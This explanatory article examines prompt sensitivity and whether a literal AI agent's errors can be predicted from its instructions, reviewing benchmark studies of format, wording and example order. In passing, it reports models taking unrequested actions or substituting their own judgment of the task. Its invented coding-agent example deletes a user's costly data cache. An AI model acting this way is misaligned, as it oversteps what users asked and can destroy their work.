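# Prompt sensitivity in language models and the limits of predicting behavior from instructions

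## The claim that a literal agent's errors can be read from its instructions

Prompt sensitivity is a language model's tendency to change its output when someone rewords, reformats or reorders its instructions without changing their meaning. For example, a company might get different behaviour from the same model after turning a paragraph of instructions into a bulleted list or reordering its worked examples.

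OpenAI and Anthropic have both released models that follow instructions more literally than their predecessors and guess less about what the author meant. One attraction of such a model is that its mistakes should be mistakes in the instructions. If an agent does exactly what someone wrote and nothing else, a person should be able to spot an error by reading the text beforehand, find the faulty line afterwards, and fix the problem by rewriting that line. Prompt sensitivity threatens this argument, because an error that depends on whether the prompt uses bullet points does not come from the meaning of the text.

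### Prompts, probabilities and agents

The *prompt* is all the text a model receives before it answers, including instructions, examples, documents, data, and descriptions of tools. The *instruction text* is the part where the author states what the model should and should not do. In a commercial product, the prompt usually starts with a *system prompt*, which the company writes and the user often never sees. The user's message follows. Many prompts also contain *few-shot examples*, which are solved cases that show the model the task. For example, a prompt might include three customer emails labeled with the right categories, followed by a fourth for the model to categorize.

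The instructions a model receives do not all have equal weight. OpenAI's *Prompt engineering*, a guide for developers, describes instructions with "differing levels of authority". Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, treats instructions in a shared email or search result as information, not commands. Even a perfectly literal model therefore needs a rule for deciding whose instructions to follow.

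A language model does not compute one fixed answer. Given a prompt x, it assigns a probability to every possible output y, which researchers write as p(y|x), "the probability of y given x". It produces text in small pieces called tokens (words or parts of words), and the probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on the prompt and on the tokens before it:

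p(y|x) = p(y₁|x) · p(y₂|x, y₁) · p(y₃|x, y₁, y₂) · …

*Sampling* means drawing each token at random according to these probabilities. The same prompt can therefore give different outputs on two runs. An error with a 5 percent chance per run has about a 64 percent chance of appearing at least once in twenty independent runs, since 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64. A reader of the instructions can usually hope to predict only the rate of error, and a single run, good or bad, is little evidence of that rate.

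A model becomes an *agent* when a program runs it in a loop and gives it tools. The model outputs a request to use a tool, such as running a command or opening a file. The program carries out the request, adds the result to the prompt, and runs the model again on the longer prompt. A small difference in the first step therefore changes the prompt for every later step. An agent's errors can also do more harm than a chatbot's, because a user can ignore a bad sentence but may not be able to recover a deleted file.

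### Literal compliance and inferred intent

*Literal compliance* means doing what the author wrote, without adding or dropping anything based on a guess about what the author wanted. *Inferred intent* means acting on a judgment of what the author wanted, even where the text doesn't specify it. For example, somebody who types "can you suggest some changes" into a coding tool may well want the changes made, but according to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, the company's current models will sometimes only suggest them.

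In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks that requests be "interpreted neither too literally nor too liberally". A user who asks for a word that means happy may want several to choose from, so giving only one is too literal. A user who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably does not want new content, so rewriting the argument is too liberal.

OpenAI's *GPT-4.1 Prompting Guide* (2025) makes the plainest case for literal models. OpenAI trained GPT-4.1 to follow instructions "more closely and more literally" than earlier models, which inferred intent more freely. The guide tells developers that if the model does something unexpected, one sentence firmly clarifying the behaviour they want is "almost always sufficient" to correct it. In one example, a developer writes that the model must call a tool before it responds to the user. If the model lacks the information the tool requires,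 it may make up the inputs or leave them empty. The rule doesn't cover that case, and a careful reader could notice the gap before running anything. OpenAI recommends adding a sentence that tells the model to ask the user for the missing information.

Anthropic's documentation changed in the same way. In 2025 Anthropic told developers that it had trained its Claude 4 models to follow instructions more precisely, and that customers who liked the "above and beyond" behaviour of older models might now have to request it. When it launched Claude Opus 4.7 in 2026, Anthropic wrote that earlier models interpreted instructions loosely or skipped parts of them, whereas the new one "takes the instructions literally". The short tutorial *Working with Claude Opus 4.7* makes a promise similar to OpenAI's: "One clear statement is sufficient". Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8* gives the fullest description.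 It says that the model does not silently extend an instruction from one item to the next or infer requests that nobody made, particularly at lower effort settings, where it spends less computation. Anthropic names precision as the benefit and recommends the model for pipelines "where you want predictable behavior".

Of these statements, only the remark about pipelines directly concerns prediction. OpenAI's "almost always sufficient" is about fixing a prompt after the model has done something the developer didn't expect, which implies that reading the prompt had not revealed the error. Anthropic's "one clear statement" is advice against repeating an instruction for emphasis. All of the statements also come from companies describing their own products. OpenAI says that its tips come from extensive internal testing but gives no success rate for the one-sentence fix, and in the same guide it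 calls language models "inherently nondeterministic" and advises developers to build tests and iterate.

The best argued treatment of predictability is in Anthropic's constitution, which generally favors cultivating a model's judgment over giving it clear rules. Rules are more transparent and predictable in advance, make violations easier to identify, do not depend on the good sense of whoever follows them, and leave less room for manipulation. But nobody can anticipate every situation, and applying a rule rigidly where it does not serve its purpose leads to bad outcomes. Judgment adapts to new cases "at some expense of predictability, transparency, and evaluability". Anthropic prefers rules where errors are so serious that predictability becomes critical, where individual judgment may not be robust enough, and where a lack of firm commitments would reward people for trying to manipulate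 the model.

That passage concerns the guidance Anthropic gives its models rather than a customer's prompt, but the reasoning carries over fairly well. An instruction works as a rule when a model follows it to the letter, and leaves room for judgment when the model reads it in light of its purpose. The predictability of rules doesn't automatically carry over, because it depends on whoever follows a rule reading it the same way every time. We can safely assume a conscientious clerk will do this, but whether a language model will is an open question.

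Models have not become steadily more literal with each release. OpenAI describes GPT-5.5 as interpreting prompts in "a literal and thorough manner", yet its *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* recommends that developers define the outcome and let the model choose the path, which leaves less text from which to infer an error. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* warns that the model can add steps that nobody requested or apply its own judgment about what the task should be. *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, also from Anthropic, mentions occasional unrequested actions, such as drafting an email or making backup branches of code, and reports that the model tends to do better when it has the reason behind a request. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra is more likely than its predecessors to ask the user a question when the answer could materially change the result, though it sometimes stops when the user would have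 preferred it to continue.

### Foreseeing, tracing and correcting

The argument for literal agents combines three abilities. *Foreseeing* an error means predicting it from the text before the agent runs, *tracing* it means finding the text responsible after it occurs, and *correcting* it means removing it by editing that text. People tend to claim all three together, but each can be possible when another is not, as examples in the developers' own documentation show.

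Code review comes closest to having all three. Suppose a company's review prompt tells the model to report only high-severity issues. Anthropic explains that Opus 4.8 may investigate as thoroughly as before, find the bugs, and then leave out those it rates below the bar. The company sees fewer bugs reported and may conclude that the new model is worse at finding them. The cause is the severity instruction, and a prompt that asks for every finding and leaves filtering to a later step should bring the missing reports back. The company could not have foreseen the problem from the prompt alone, because the same wording had caused no such harm with an earlier model that followed it less faithfully. Anthropic gave a similar warning when it launched Opus 4.7, that prompts written for older models can produce unexpected results, and OpenAI cautions that even different snapshots of models within one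 family can behave differently. At most, then, someone who knows the particular model can foresee its errors from the text.

Developers can sometimes trace an error to an instruction even when they could not have predicted it. Claude Opus 5 normally does some hidden reasoning before it answers, and developers can switch this off. With reasoning off, the model sometimes leaks internal markup tags into its visible output, and Anthropic has found that a system prompt rule telling the model not to think makes this happen more often. Hardly anyone would predict stray markup from that rule, but once the connection is known, a developer can find the rule and delete it.

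An added instruction can also reduce an error that no sentence in the prompt caused. In the same configuration, Opus 5 occasionally writes a tool request into its answer as ordinary text, so the tool never runs. A setting causes this, but Anthropic offers a short instruction that reduces both problems. It notes that a general rule against internal tags works better than instructions that name the thinking tags specifically, which a reader would be unlikely to guess.

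In other cases, people know about an error in advance, but the obvious edit does not remove it. Opus 4.8 has a house style for web pages, with cream backgrounds, serif headings and terracotta accents, and it uses this style even for dashboards and banking software, where it looks wrong. Adding "don't use cream" tends to move the model to another fixed palette. Specifying colours and typefaces in detail works, as does having the model propose several directions first. People predict the cream from experience with the model, not from the original instructions, which don't mention colour.

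### What the claim requires of a model

Let E stand for all the outputs that contain some particular error, and p(E|x) for the total probability of those outputs given prompt x. Defining E by what the agent does is deliberate: two reports that list the same files in different words should count as the same behaviour. Suppose x and x′ are two prompts with the same meaning. If the error is to be readable from the meaning of the instructions, then

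|p(E|x) − p(E|x′)| ≤ ε

for some small ε. The chance of the error has to stay nearly the same across all the ways of phrasing one request.

Suppose a reader predicts errors from meaning alone and so gives the same forecast q for two prompts, x and x′, that have the same meaning. If the true error rates differ by d, the reader's two forecasting errors add up to at least d, because |q − p(E|x)| + |q − p(E|x′)| ≥ |p(E|x) − p(E|x′)|. The forecast is therefore off by at least d/2 on at least one of the prompts. Reading for meaning with more care or expertise cannot reduce this minimum error. A reader who has studied how this particular model reacts to lists and headings might do better, but would no longer be predicting from meaning alone.

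Besides being stable, the model must change its behaviour when the meaning of the prompt changes, and in the direction the author asked for, because a model that ignored its prompt entirely would also satisfy the inequality. If the author adds an exception that rules out the error, p(E|x) has to fall. Otherwise the correction fails however stable the model is, as with the designer who bans cream and gets another stock palette.

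Models should be sensitive to the meaning of a prompt, but they are also sensitive to its form, which is unwanted. As an example of the first kind, OpenAI reports in its guide to GPT-4.1 that three added instructions (keep going until the task is done, use tools instead of guessing, plan before acting) raised the model's score by close to 20 percent on an internal run of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. The guide also describes effects of form. Passing tool descriptions through the dedicated field of OpenAI's interface, instead of pasting them into the system prompt, raised the pass rate by 2 percent. With long documents, placing instructions both above and below the material worked better than placing them in only one position. Collections of documents in the JSON data format "performed particularly poorly" compared with two alternatives. The benchmark experiments, which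 vary form systematically, have found much larger effects on some models.

It is sometimes unclear whether a change to a prompt alters its meaning or only its form. Capital letters add no new request, but human readers take them as a sign of priority, and OpenAI warns that they can make GPT-4.1 follow an instruction too strictly. Anthropic advises softening "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool" to "Use this tool" for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which may otherwise overuse the tool. A numbered list can imply a sequence that a paragraph leaves open. When two instructions conflict, GPT-4.1 tends to follow the one nearer the end, so swapping them can change the outcome, and it is hard to say whether a competent reader would consider the swapped version the same request. Fair test cases are those where readers would readily agree on whether the request has changed.

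### An invented example: deleting temporary files

The following case is made up, including its numbers. A user gives a coding agent this instruction:

> When you have finished, delete the temporary files in the project folder and report what you removed.

The folder contains some scratch scripts and a subfolder named "tmp", which holds a cache of processed data that took the user nine hours to compute. The agent deletes both and reports the deletions, and the user is furious about losing the cache.

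This error was visible in the prompt, because "temporary files" is a broad phrase, the prompt made no exception, and a folder called "tmp" falls under it on any ordinary reading. Anthropic recommends showing a prompt to a colleague with little context to see whether it confuses them. That test would probably have caught the error, since a colleague with the folder open would have asked about the cache. The error is also quick to trace, because the agent's report lists the cache and the prompt contains the phrase that covers it. To correct it, the user can add "except the data cache" or have the agent ask before it deletes anything hard to rebuild. Anthropic publishes sample instructions of both kinds, one for having the agent remove its temporary files at the end of a task and another for having it check with the user before destructive operations.

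An agent working from inferred intent might have noticed the size and age of the cache and spared it. Another time, it might also have spared the scratch scripts, on the theory that the user still needed them. The literal agent's supporters have a point here, because although its mistake was worse, somebody could have predicted it from the instructions.

Now the user, having fixed the exception, tidies the instruction into a list:

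> When you have finished:
> - Delete the temporary files in the project folder, except the data cache.
> - Report what you removed.

The agent deletes the right files and stops without a report. Over many runs, it omits the report 2 percent of the time with the sentence and 30 percent with the list. No reader would have predicted the difference, and Anthropic's colleague test does not help, because a colleague would find both versions clear. A colleague's confusion suggests a problem with the prompt, but their understanding does not guarantee that the model will follow it. By the calculation above, a forecast based on meaning alone is off by at least 14 percentage points for at least one version.

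Tracing the error back to the prompt works no better. The line that asks for a report is present and correct, so inspecting the failed prompt reveals no mistake. Comparing the two versions would point to the list format, but only if the user had kept the old version, thought to suspect the bullets, and run each version enough times to tell 30 percent from 2 percent. The user can probably still correct the error by trial, either by going back to the sentence or by adding "always end with a report" and checking whether that helps, but reading the prompt did not show them what to edit.

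A defender of literal agents could reply that an agent that omits a report it was told to write isn't following its instructions literally, so the example doesn't count against the claim. That is correct by definition, but it makes the claim true of an ideal agent and leaves open whether any real model comes close. Training a model not to guess at unstated wishes may not make it carry out stated ones reliably in whatever form they arrive. To find out how far a particular model falls short, a developer has to vary the form of a prompt while keeping its meaning fixed, and count the changes in the model's behavior.

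## Benchmark experiments that change format, wording and example order

Researchers have run tests of this kind since at least 2021, mostly on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. They keep the questions the same, write the prompt in several forms that a competent reader would treat as equivalent, and compare the model's scores. They usually summarize the results with the *spread*, which is the best score minus the worst. For example, if a model gets 80 percent of questions right when a colon follows the word "Question" and 65 percent when a dash does, the spread is 15 percentage points.

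A benchmark score measures whether answers are correct, not whether the model followed the prompt's instructions. If a prompt asks for the letter of the right option and the model replies "B" when the answer is "C", it has followed the instruction but got the question wrong. If it replies with a paragraph about the topic, it hasn't followed the instruction, but a benchmark will often score both replies as zero. These experiments therefore show fairly directly how a prompt's form affects a model's competence at a task, but only indirectly how it affects whether the model follows instructions.

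### The order of the examples

In one test in *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave a small version of OpenAI's GPT-3 few-shot prompts with four film reviews labeled "positive" or "negative" and had it label further reviews. They drew ten different sets of four reviews and tried all 24 orders of each set. Changing only the order could move accuracy from 54.3 percent to 93.4 percent.

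Guessing would score about 50 percent on this task, so the model did little better than chance with a bad order and came close to the best systems of the time with a good one. Few people would think that reordering four examples changes the prompt's meaning. A forecast based only on meaning would therefore give both orders the same score, and it would be off by almost 20 points for at least one of them.

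The choice of examples and the layout of the prompt also affected accuracy. Zhao and colleagues wrote 14 additional formats for the same task, some styled as conversations and others as web pages. Some formats did better than others on average, but accuracy depended heavily on the choice of examples in all of them. Neither using up to sixteen examples nor using larger versions of GPT-3 reliably helped. On a task with fourteen topic categories, adding a single example to a prompt that had none lowered average accuracy from 36.0 to 25.9 percent. The researchers traced much of the variation to a bias towards answers that appear often or late in the prompt. Someone who knows about this bias could guess that ending a prompt with two negative reviews will make the model more likely to answer "negative", but only because of experience with GPT-3.

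Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, summarize two studies of example order. In 2022, Yao Lu and colleagues found that order alone could cause large swings in performance and that the best order for one model often failed to carry over to another. But in 2024, Amanda Bertsch and colleagues found that models became much less sensitive to order when the prompt contained hundreds of examples, far more than the handful most people include in instructions for an agent.

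### FormatSpread: searching the space of equivalent formats

A researcher who writes a few prompt variants by hand may happen to pick unusually good or bad ones. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with FormatSpread, a method that defines a large space of equivalent formats and searches it automatically.

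It starts with a grammar, a set of rules for building prompts out of fields. Each field has a label such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for the text. Punctuation or spacing joins the fields. One format might be "Passage: … || Answer: …", and another might put "PASSAGE - …" and "ANSWER - …" on separate lines. For multiple-choice questions, the grammar also varies the option numbering (A, a, 1, I) and the brackets around each number or letter.

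Two formats count as equivalent if they have the same structure and labels, so that only capitalization, punctuation, spacing and numbering can differ. The researchers left out synonyms because swapping "Passage" for "Text" might change the meaning slightly. If the options change from A and B to I and II, the program also changes any instruction that mentions them. Other rules exclude layouts that nobody would write. The researchers also kept the solved examples and their order fixed.

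Given formats p₁ to pₙ, a dataset D and an accuracy measure m, the definition of spread is

spread = maxᵢ m(pᵢ, D) − minᵢ m(pᵢ, D)

Computing this exactly means running every format on every question. With 320 formats and 2,500 questions, that comes to 800,000 answers for one model on one task. FormatSpread saves most of this cost with *Thompson sampling*, a method for finding the best of many options when each trial costs money:

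1. For every format, the program keeps a probability distribution over its unknown accuracy. At the start, all formats share the same distribution, centred on the accuracy of the format that came with the task.
2. The program draws one random value from each distribution and picks the format with the highest draw.
3. It runs that format on a small batch of questions that the format has not yet seen, and updates the distribution with the number of right and wrong answers.
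4. It repeats this until it has used half the budget. It then looks for the worst format in the same way, picking the lowest draw each time and keeping what it has already learned.

The distributions are Beta distributions, whose two parameters work roughly like counts of successes and failures. If the original format scores 60 percent, every format starts at Beta(7.5, 5), whose mean is 0.6. A format that then gets 15 of 20 questions right moves to Beta(22.5, 10), whose mean is about 0.69. Mediocre formats rarely produce the highest or lowest draw, so the program tests them on few questions. With 320 formats and 2,500 questions, Sclar and colleagues could estimate the spread to within 2 points using 5 percent of the full set of answers.

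The study covered 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. The models were three sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2, two versions of Falcon, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, all now several generations old. With ten random formats per task, the median spread was 7.5 points, and a fifth of the tasks had a spread of at least 15 points in every LLaMA-2 setting. The largest spread in the paper's abstract is 76 points, for the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. In a wider search over 320 formats, the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 had a median spread of 17.1 points and a maximum of 87.6, while GPT-3.5 had a median of 6.4 and a maximum of 56.2.

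The maximum figures are easy to misread because a spread compares only the two most extreme formats, and it can only grow as a researcher tries more. Sclar and colleagues estimate that going from ten formats to twenty would widen the spread by at least 5 points on about 17 percent of tasks. When they measured 500 formats per task on the smallest LLaMA-2 model, the median standard deviation was about 4 points. Two formats that a user might choose will therefore usually differ by a few points, though on some tasks they can differ by dozens.

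### Whether anyone could guess the good formats

Sclar and colleagues ran several tests that bear on whether people can learn which formats work, and the results are discouraging. If people could learn this, they could follow a style guide, and a large spread would do less to weaken the case for literal agents.

A single edit to the format could change accuracy greatly. On a task that asks the model to sort short passages into four kinds of stereotype, one format put a colon after "passage" and "answer". Replacing the colons with spaces raised accuracy from 4.3 to 82.6 percent. On another task, deleting the space before each piece of text raised accuracy from 41.8 to 61.6 percent. Most edits had much smaller effects. When the researchers scored the model by which valid answer it gave the highest probability, about 11 percent of single edits changed accuracy by at least 5 points.

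The colon result also depends on the scoring method. When the researchers instead checked the text the model generated, the version with colons did better on the same task, by 61.2 percent to 33.2 percent. Critics have argued that scoring methods exaggerate prompt sensitivity, and this reversal gives that argument some support. Under either method, a person reading the two prompts would have had no reason to prefer one to the other.

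The researchers next checked whether any single feature predicted accuracy, using 500 formats on each of 31 tasks. Capitalization predicted almost nothing, since the middle halves of the accuracy distributions for different capitalizations overlapped on 97 percent of tasks. The separator after a label was more predictive. On 43 percent of tasks, accuracy differed clearly between at least two separators, but the best separator varied from task to task. The researchers also found no reliable way to predict which tasks have a large spread. Average prompt length, for instance, had almost no correlation with the size of the spread.

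Accuracy also did not change steadily over successive small edits. Sclar and colleagues edited a format once to get a second format, then again to get a third. If accuracy varied smoothly across formats, it would often rise twice or fall twice along such a path. Three numbers in random order do this one time in three. The researchers found it in 32.4 percent of cases on multiple-choice tasks and 33.6 percent on the others, about the rate expected by chance. A developer who has just improved a prompt by changing its punctuation therefore has no reason to expect that a similar change will improve it further, and has to test each version.

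The relative performance of formats also carried over poorly between models. A format that beat another on one model did so on a second model only 56 to 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Changing the format could also reverse which model scored higher. When the 13-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2 differed by at least 2 points under one format, the lower-scoring model led by at least 2 points under a different format about 14 percent of the time.

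A developer can still find a prompt that works. Sclar and colleagues say that someone building a product can reasonably choose one format that performs well enough and keep it. That developer knows how the prompt behaves because they tested it, but the results may not hold if the model changes.

### One character between the examples

Su and colleagues gave models some solved examples followed by a question, and varied only the single character that separated one example from the next. They tried thirty separators, including the comma, the hash sign, the question mark and the line break. The main benchmark was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers subjects from history to mathematics.

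On MMLU, the spread was 18.3 points for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, 23.5 for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and 29.4 for Google's Gemma-2-9B. A Llama model almost nine times the size of the 8B version had a spread of 16.1 points. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the larger Llama had a wider spread than the smaller one, at 40 points against 29. OpenAI's GPT-4o had the largest MMLU spread, at 45.6 points. But on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the spreads for the four open models were only 1.8 to 10.5 points. How much the separator matters depends heavily on the combination of model and benchmark.

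Two separators account for most of GPT-4o's large spread. It scored 33.0 percent with a question mark between examples and 48.9 percent with a colon, but between 61.0 and 78.6 percent with each of the other 28 separators. Without the two outliers, the spread falls from 45.6 points to 17.6. The pattern is even clearer for Gemma on CommonsenseQA, where it scored 65.0 percent with the question mark and between 79.0 and 81.4 percent with the other 29 separators. Hardly anyone would separate examples with question marks, so spreads like these overstate the risk to an ordinary user. The larger Llama's scores on CommonsenseQA, however, are scattered throughout the range from 35 to 75 percent.

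The separators that worked well also differed between models. An exclamation mark gave the highest MMLU score for Gemma, Qwen and the larger Llama, but the third lowest for GPT-4o. A line break, which most people would use, was the best choice for the smaller Llama and slightly below average for GPT-4o. There may be a reason for these differences, but someone writing a prompt could not find it in the prompt itself.

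The researchers also tried a correction any prompt writer could make, adding a sentence before the examples to name the character that separated them. Average scores rose on all three benchmarks for each of the three models they tried it on. Qwen gained 14.2 points on MMLU, and the smaller Llama went from 29.9 to 57.8 percent on CommonsenseQA. A defender of literal instructions could fairly claim this as a success, because the more explicit prompt improved the models' scores.

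The sentence raised the average but did not always narrow the spread between separators, so Su and colleagues' conclusion that it makes models more robust is only partly true. The larger Llama's spread on CommonsenseQA fell from 40 points to 18, and Qwen's spread on MMLU also fell. But the larger Llama's spread on MMLU stayed at about 16 points, and the smaller Llama's spread on CommonsenseQA grew from 29 points to 46, because some separators gained far more than others. Even with the format explained in words, a prompt writer still could not tell which separators would do badly.

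### Brittlebench: typos, padding and paraphrase

By 2024, researchers were arguing that a score from one prompt is not enough. Moran Mizrahi and colleagues called for evaluations that use many prompts. Bowen Cao and colleagues built a set of queries paraphrased by a language model and argued that the worst score across the versions is more informative than the average, according to Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) in *Brittlebench*. It is sensible to consider the worst case when a model can delete files, because a good average doesn't protect a user whose wording produces a bad result.

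Romanou and colleagues apply a wide range of changes to existing benchmarks and include two commercial models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. The following figures come from the October 2026 version of their paper, and earlier versions give different ones. The changes fall into four groups:

- *Word-level changes* damage the text of the question. They include typos, missing short words such as "of" and "the", extra spaces, and words that run together or break apart.
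- *Padding* puts five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at the beginning and end of the prompt.
- *Augmentation* adds material, such as a persona for the model to adopt, an emotional appeal or an explanatory restatement.
- *Paraphrase* has GPT-4o reword the question by changing its vocabulary, its sentence structure, or both freely.

A change counts as preserving meaning if the correct answer stays the same and the question still contains everything needed to answer it. GPT-5 judged 2,400 questions altered by the four riskiest word-level changes and found five that had lost something crucial or had it altered. Human experts checked a smaller sample and largely agreed with GPT-5. This standard is looser than FormatSpread's because a persona adds something to the prompt, even if the answer to a physics question should not depend on it.

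The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell with each change, averaged across six multiple-choice benchmarks. A minus sign means accuracy rose.

| Change to the prompt | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5, minimal reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| *Accuracy with no change* | *78.6* | *74.0* |
| Typos | 4.3 | 9.3 |
| Short common words missing | 4.6 | 8.3 |
| Runs of extra spaces | 6.5 | 4.5 |
| Spaces around punctuation | 0.2 | 3.7 |
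| Words run together | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| Words broken apart | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| Padding with quotation marks | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Padding with spaces | −1.5 | −0.8 |
| Padding with line breaks | −1.0 | 0.1 |
| Persona | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Emotional appeal | 0.6 | 4.1 |
| Explanatory restatement | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| Paraphrase: vocabulary | 0.1 | 4.8 |
| Paraphrase: sentence structure | 0.4 | 5.7 |
| Paraphrase: free | −0.1 | 4.6 |

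Typos lowered Opus 4.5's accuracy more than ten times as much as the worst paraphrase did. This is fairly favorable to the claim about literal agents, because an author can remove typos by proofreading but can't avoid choosing between two clear ways of saying something. The typos were also heavy, since the default setting gave each word a one-in-two chance of being altered. Ordinary rewording changed average accuracy by less than half a point, and a forecast based on meaning would have been close to right for every version. Part of this stability may come from the method, however. Romanou and colleagues point out that GPT-4o could have made the questions easier by putting them into more standard language, so people's own rewordings might affect accuracy more.

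GPT-5 shows a different pattern. Almost every change to the words of the question, including careful paraphrases, lowered its average score by between 3.5 and 9.5 points, while padding, which leaves the question intact, had almost no effect. GPT-5 may have seen these public questions in training and done best on their exact wording, but Romanou and colleagues did not test this. They ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, as many people do to save money, so the results may not apply when the model reasons at greater length. The results also differed widely between the six benchmarks, and the 95 percent interval for GPT-5's worst paraphrase loss runs from 0.7 to 12.4 points.

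Both models date from 2025, and both companies have since released several newer ones. Results about format transferred poorly between the older models, so it would be unwise to read these numbers as estimates for Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra.

Padding lowered accuracy more in smaller open models. For example, putting quotation marks around the prompt cut the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 43.5 to 21.9 percent. Because changes hurt some models more than others, a single change altered the ranking of the six open models in 63 percent of cases. Combining two changes usually lowered accuracy further, and for Qwen3-8B some pairs lowered accuracy on MMLU by as much as 45 percent. The order of the two changes could also affect the result.

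On HumanEval, a benchmark on which the model writes short programs that have to pass automatic tests, word-level changes reduced Qwen-32B's score from 37.2 to 0.9 percent. The model's program was often otherwise correct, but it copied the broken spelling from the prompt, so that a variable named "number" became "numbe r" and the program would not run. An attentive reader could have foreseen this failure, unlike most in these experiments, and anyone who looked at the output could trace it to the prompt. Arguably, the model took the prompt too literally. Padding broke no words but still lowered the score from 37.2 to 30.7 percent. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, padding cut the same model's score from 65.1 to 20.5 percent, with no visible damage to explain the drop.

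### Whether reasoning helps

Romanou and colleagues tested whether Opus 4.5 is less sensitive to prompt changes when it uses *chain of thought*, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering. They used the three most harmful word-level changes, which were typos, missing short words and extra spaces. Reasoning first might help because the model could restate a garbled question to itself.

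The changes lowered accuracy by 2.79 points without chain of thought, from 92.0 to 89.2 percent, and by 2.38 points with it, from 93.0 to 90.6 percent. Chain of thought therefore reduced the loss by only about a seventh, though the difference is statistically significant. A judge model rated the reasoning as slightly worse when the question contained errors, which may be why it did not help more.

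These losses are smaller than the 4 to 6 points that Opus 4.5 lost under the same three changes in the main experiment, and the starting accuracy is much higher. For this comparison, the researchers excluded every question for which their program could not extract an answer from the model's output. Some of the loss in the main experiment may therefore come from answers the program could not read, although the two analyses may also weight the benchmarks differently.

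### Splitting the variation between questions and prompts

An average score can stay the same while the model changes its answers to many individual questions. If a rewording fixes ten answers and spoils ten others, accuracy does not change, but a user who cares about one of the spoiled answers has seen the model go from right to wrong for no good reason. These flips matter for the claim about literal agents because people want to predict what an agent will do with their own request.

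Romanou and colleagues measure this by splitting the variation in a model's results into two parts. Let Y be 1 when the model answers correctly and 0 when it does not. Let D stand for the question and P for the version of the prompt. Then

Var(Y) = Var_D(E_P[Y | D]) + E_D[Var_P(Y | D)]

The term Var_D(E_P[Y | D]) measures how much questions differ in difficulty. It is the variance, across questions, of each question's average result over all versions of the prompt. The term E_D[Var_P(Y | D)] measures prompt sensitivity. It is the variance of each question's result across versions, averaged over all questions. If the model answers a question correctly in a fraction r of the versions, that question contributes r(1 − r) to the average, which is zero when the model is always right or always wrong and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when it is right half the time.

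In a made-up example, a model answers ten questions under ten versions of a prompt. It always gets six questions right and two wrong. It gets question nine right only in the first five versions and question ten right only in the last five. Overall accuracy is 70 percent, so the total variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The two unstable questions each have a variance of 0.25 across versions and the other eight have none, so the average variance due to prompt form is 0.05. The remaining 0.16 comes from differences in difficulty between questions. Prompt form therefore accounts for 0.05/0.21, or about 24 percent, of the variance. Yet every version scores 70 percent, so a researcher who looked only at the spread in scores would find it to be zero and conclude that form makes no difference.

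In the actual data, the prompt term made up roughly half the variance for most open models and more than about a quarter for the commercial ones. This share is different from the fraction of answers that changed. In the made-up example, changed answers to two questions in ten are enough to produce a share of 24 percent. The prompt term can also be a large share of a small total when a model is very accurate, and the commercial models did have less variance overall.

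The prompt share is an upper bound because Romanou and colleagues ran each version of each prompt only once, so they cannot separate the effect of the wording from the randomness of sampling. If a model gets a question right half the time however it is phrased, its results across ten versions would vary by chance, and the formula would attribute all of that variation to the prompt. The researchers derive a longer formula with a third term for differences between runs, but estimating it requires running every prompt several times. They set Opus 4.5 to choose the most probable token at each step, which should reduce the randomness, though they acknowledge that some may remain in models they can access only through a company's servers.

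The share also depends on which changes the researchers chose, and harsher ones would raise it. It is therefore better for comparing models within the same experiment than as a fixed property of any model. Because the formula records only whether answers are right or wrong, it misses cases where a new wording moves the model from one wrong answer to another. That is harmless on a multiple-choice exam, but it matters for an agent with access to someone's files, where one wrong action might leave a scratch file behind and another might delete nine hours of work.

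## Re-scored and repeated tests: how much of the variation is real

Some of the variation in benchmark scores comes from how researchers mark the answers. A model can pick the right option and still lose the point because the marking program doesn't recognise how the answer was worded. Changing the prompt's format often changes the form of the reply too, so strict marking can make a model's knowledge look unstable when only its phrasing has changed.

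Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that this explains much of the prompt sensitivity that earlier studies reported. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, using twelve versions of the prompt that GPT-4o had paraphrased from the originals. They compared the usual automatic scores with those from a judge model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which saw the question and the correct answer and decided whether the tested model's reply matched.

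### How a right answer loses its mark

On NarrativeQA, a set of questions about novels and film scripts, the usual scoring program counts the words that a reply shares with the reference answer. If the reference is "50 years" and the model writes "Fifty years", only one of the two words matches and the reply scores 0.5 out of 1. A new prompt that made the model write digits would raise its score, even though the original answer was already correct.

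Multiple-choice tests often use answer likelihood, where the scoring program doesn't read a reply but counts the option the model finds most probable as its answer. One of Hua and colleagues' prompts tells the model to reply "I have chosen option" followed by its choice. A model that follows this instruction will put nearly all its probability on "I" as the first word. If the program compares the probabilities of the letters A to D at that point, all four will be very small, and the largest may reveal little about which option the model would have named.

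### What changes with a judge model

Under likelihood scoring, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2-9B on the ARC-Challenge science questions ranged from 25 to 90 percent across the twelve prompts, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the judge scored the model's written replies instead, average accuracy was 90 percent and the standard deviation was half a point.

Hua and colleagues also checked whether different prompts rank the models in the same order. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, around 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. With four models, swapping two adjacent models in the ranking lowers it from 1 to 0.8. The table gives the average over all pairs of prompts, using the same models for both scoring methods. The last column comes from a separate check by human markers.

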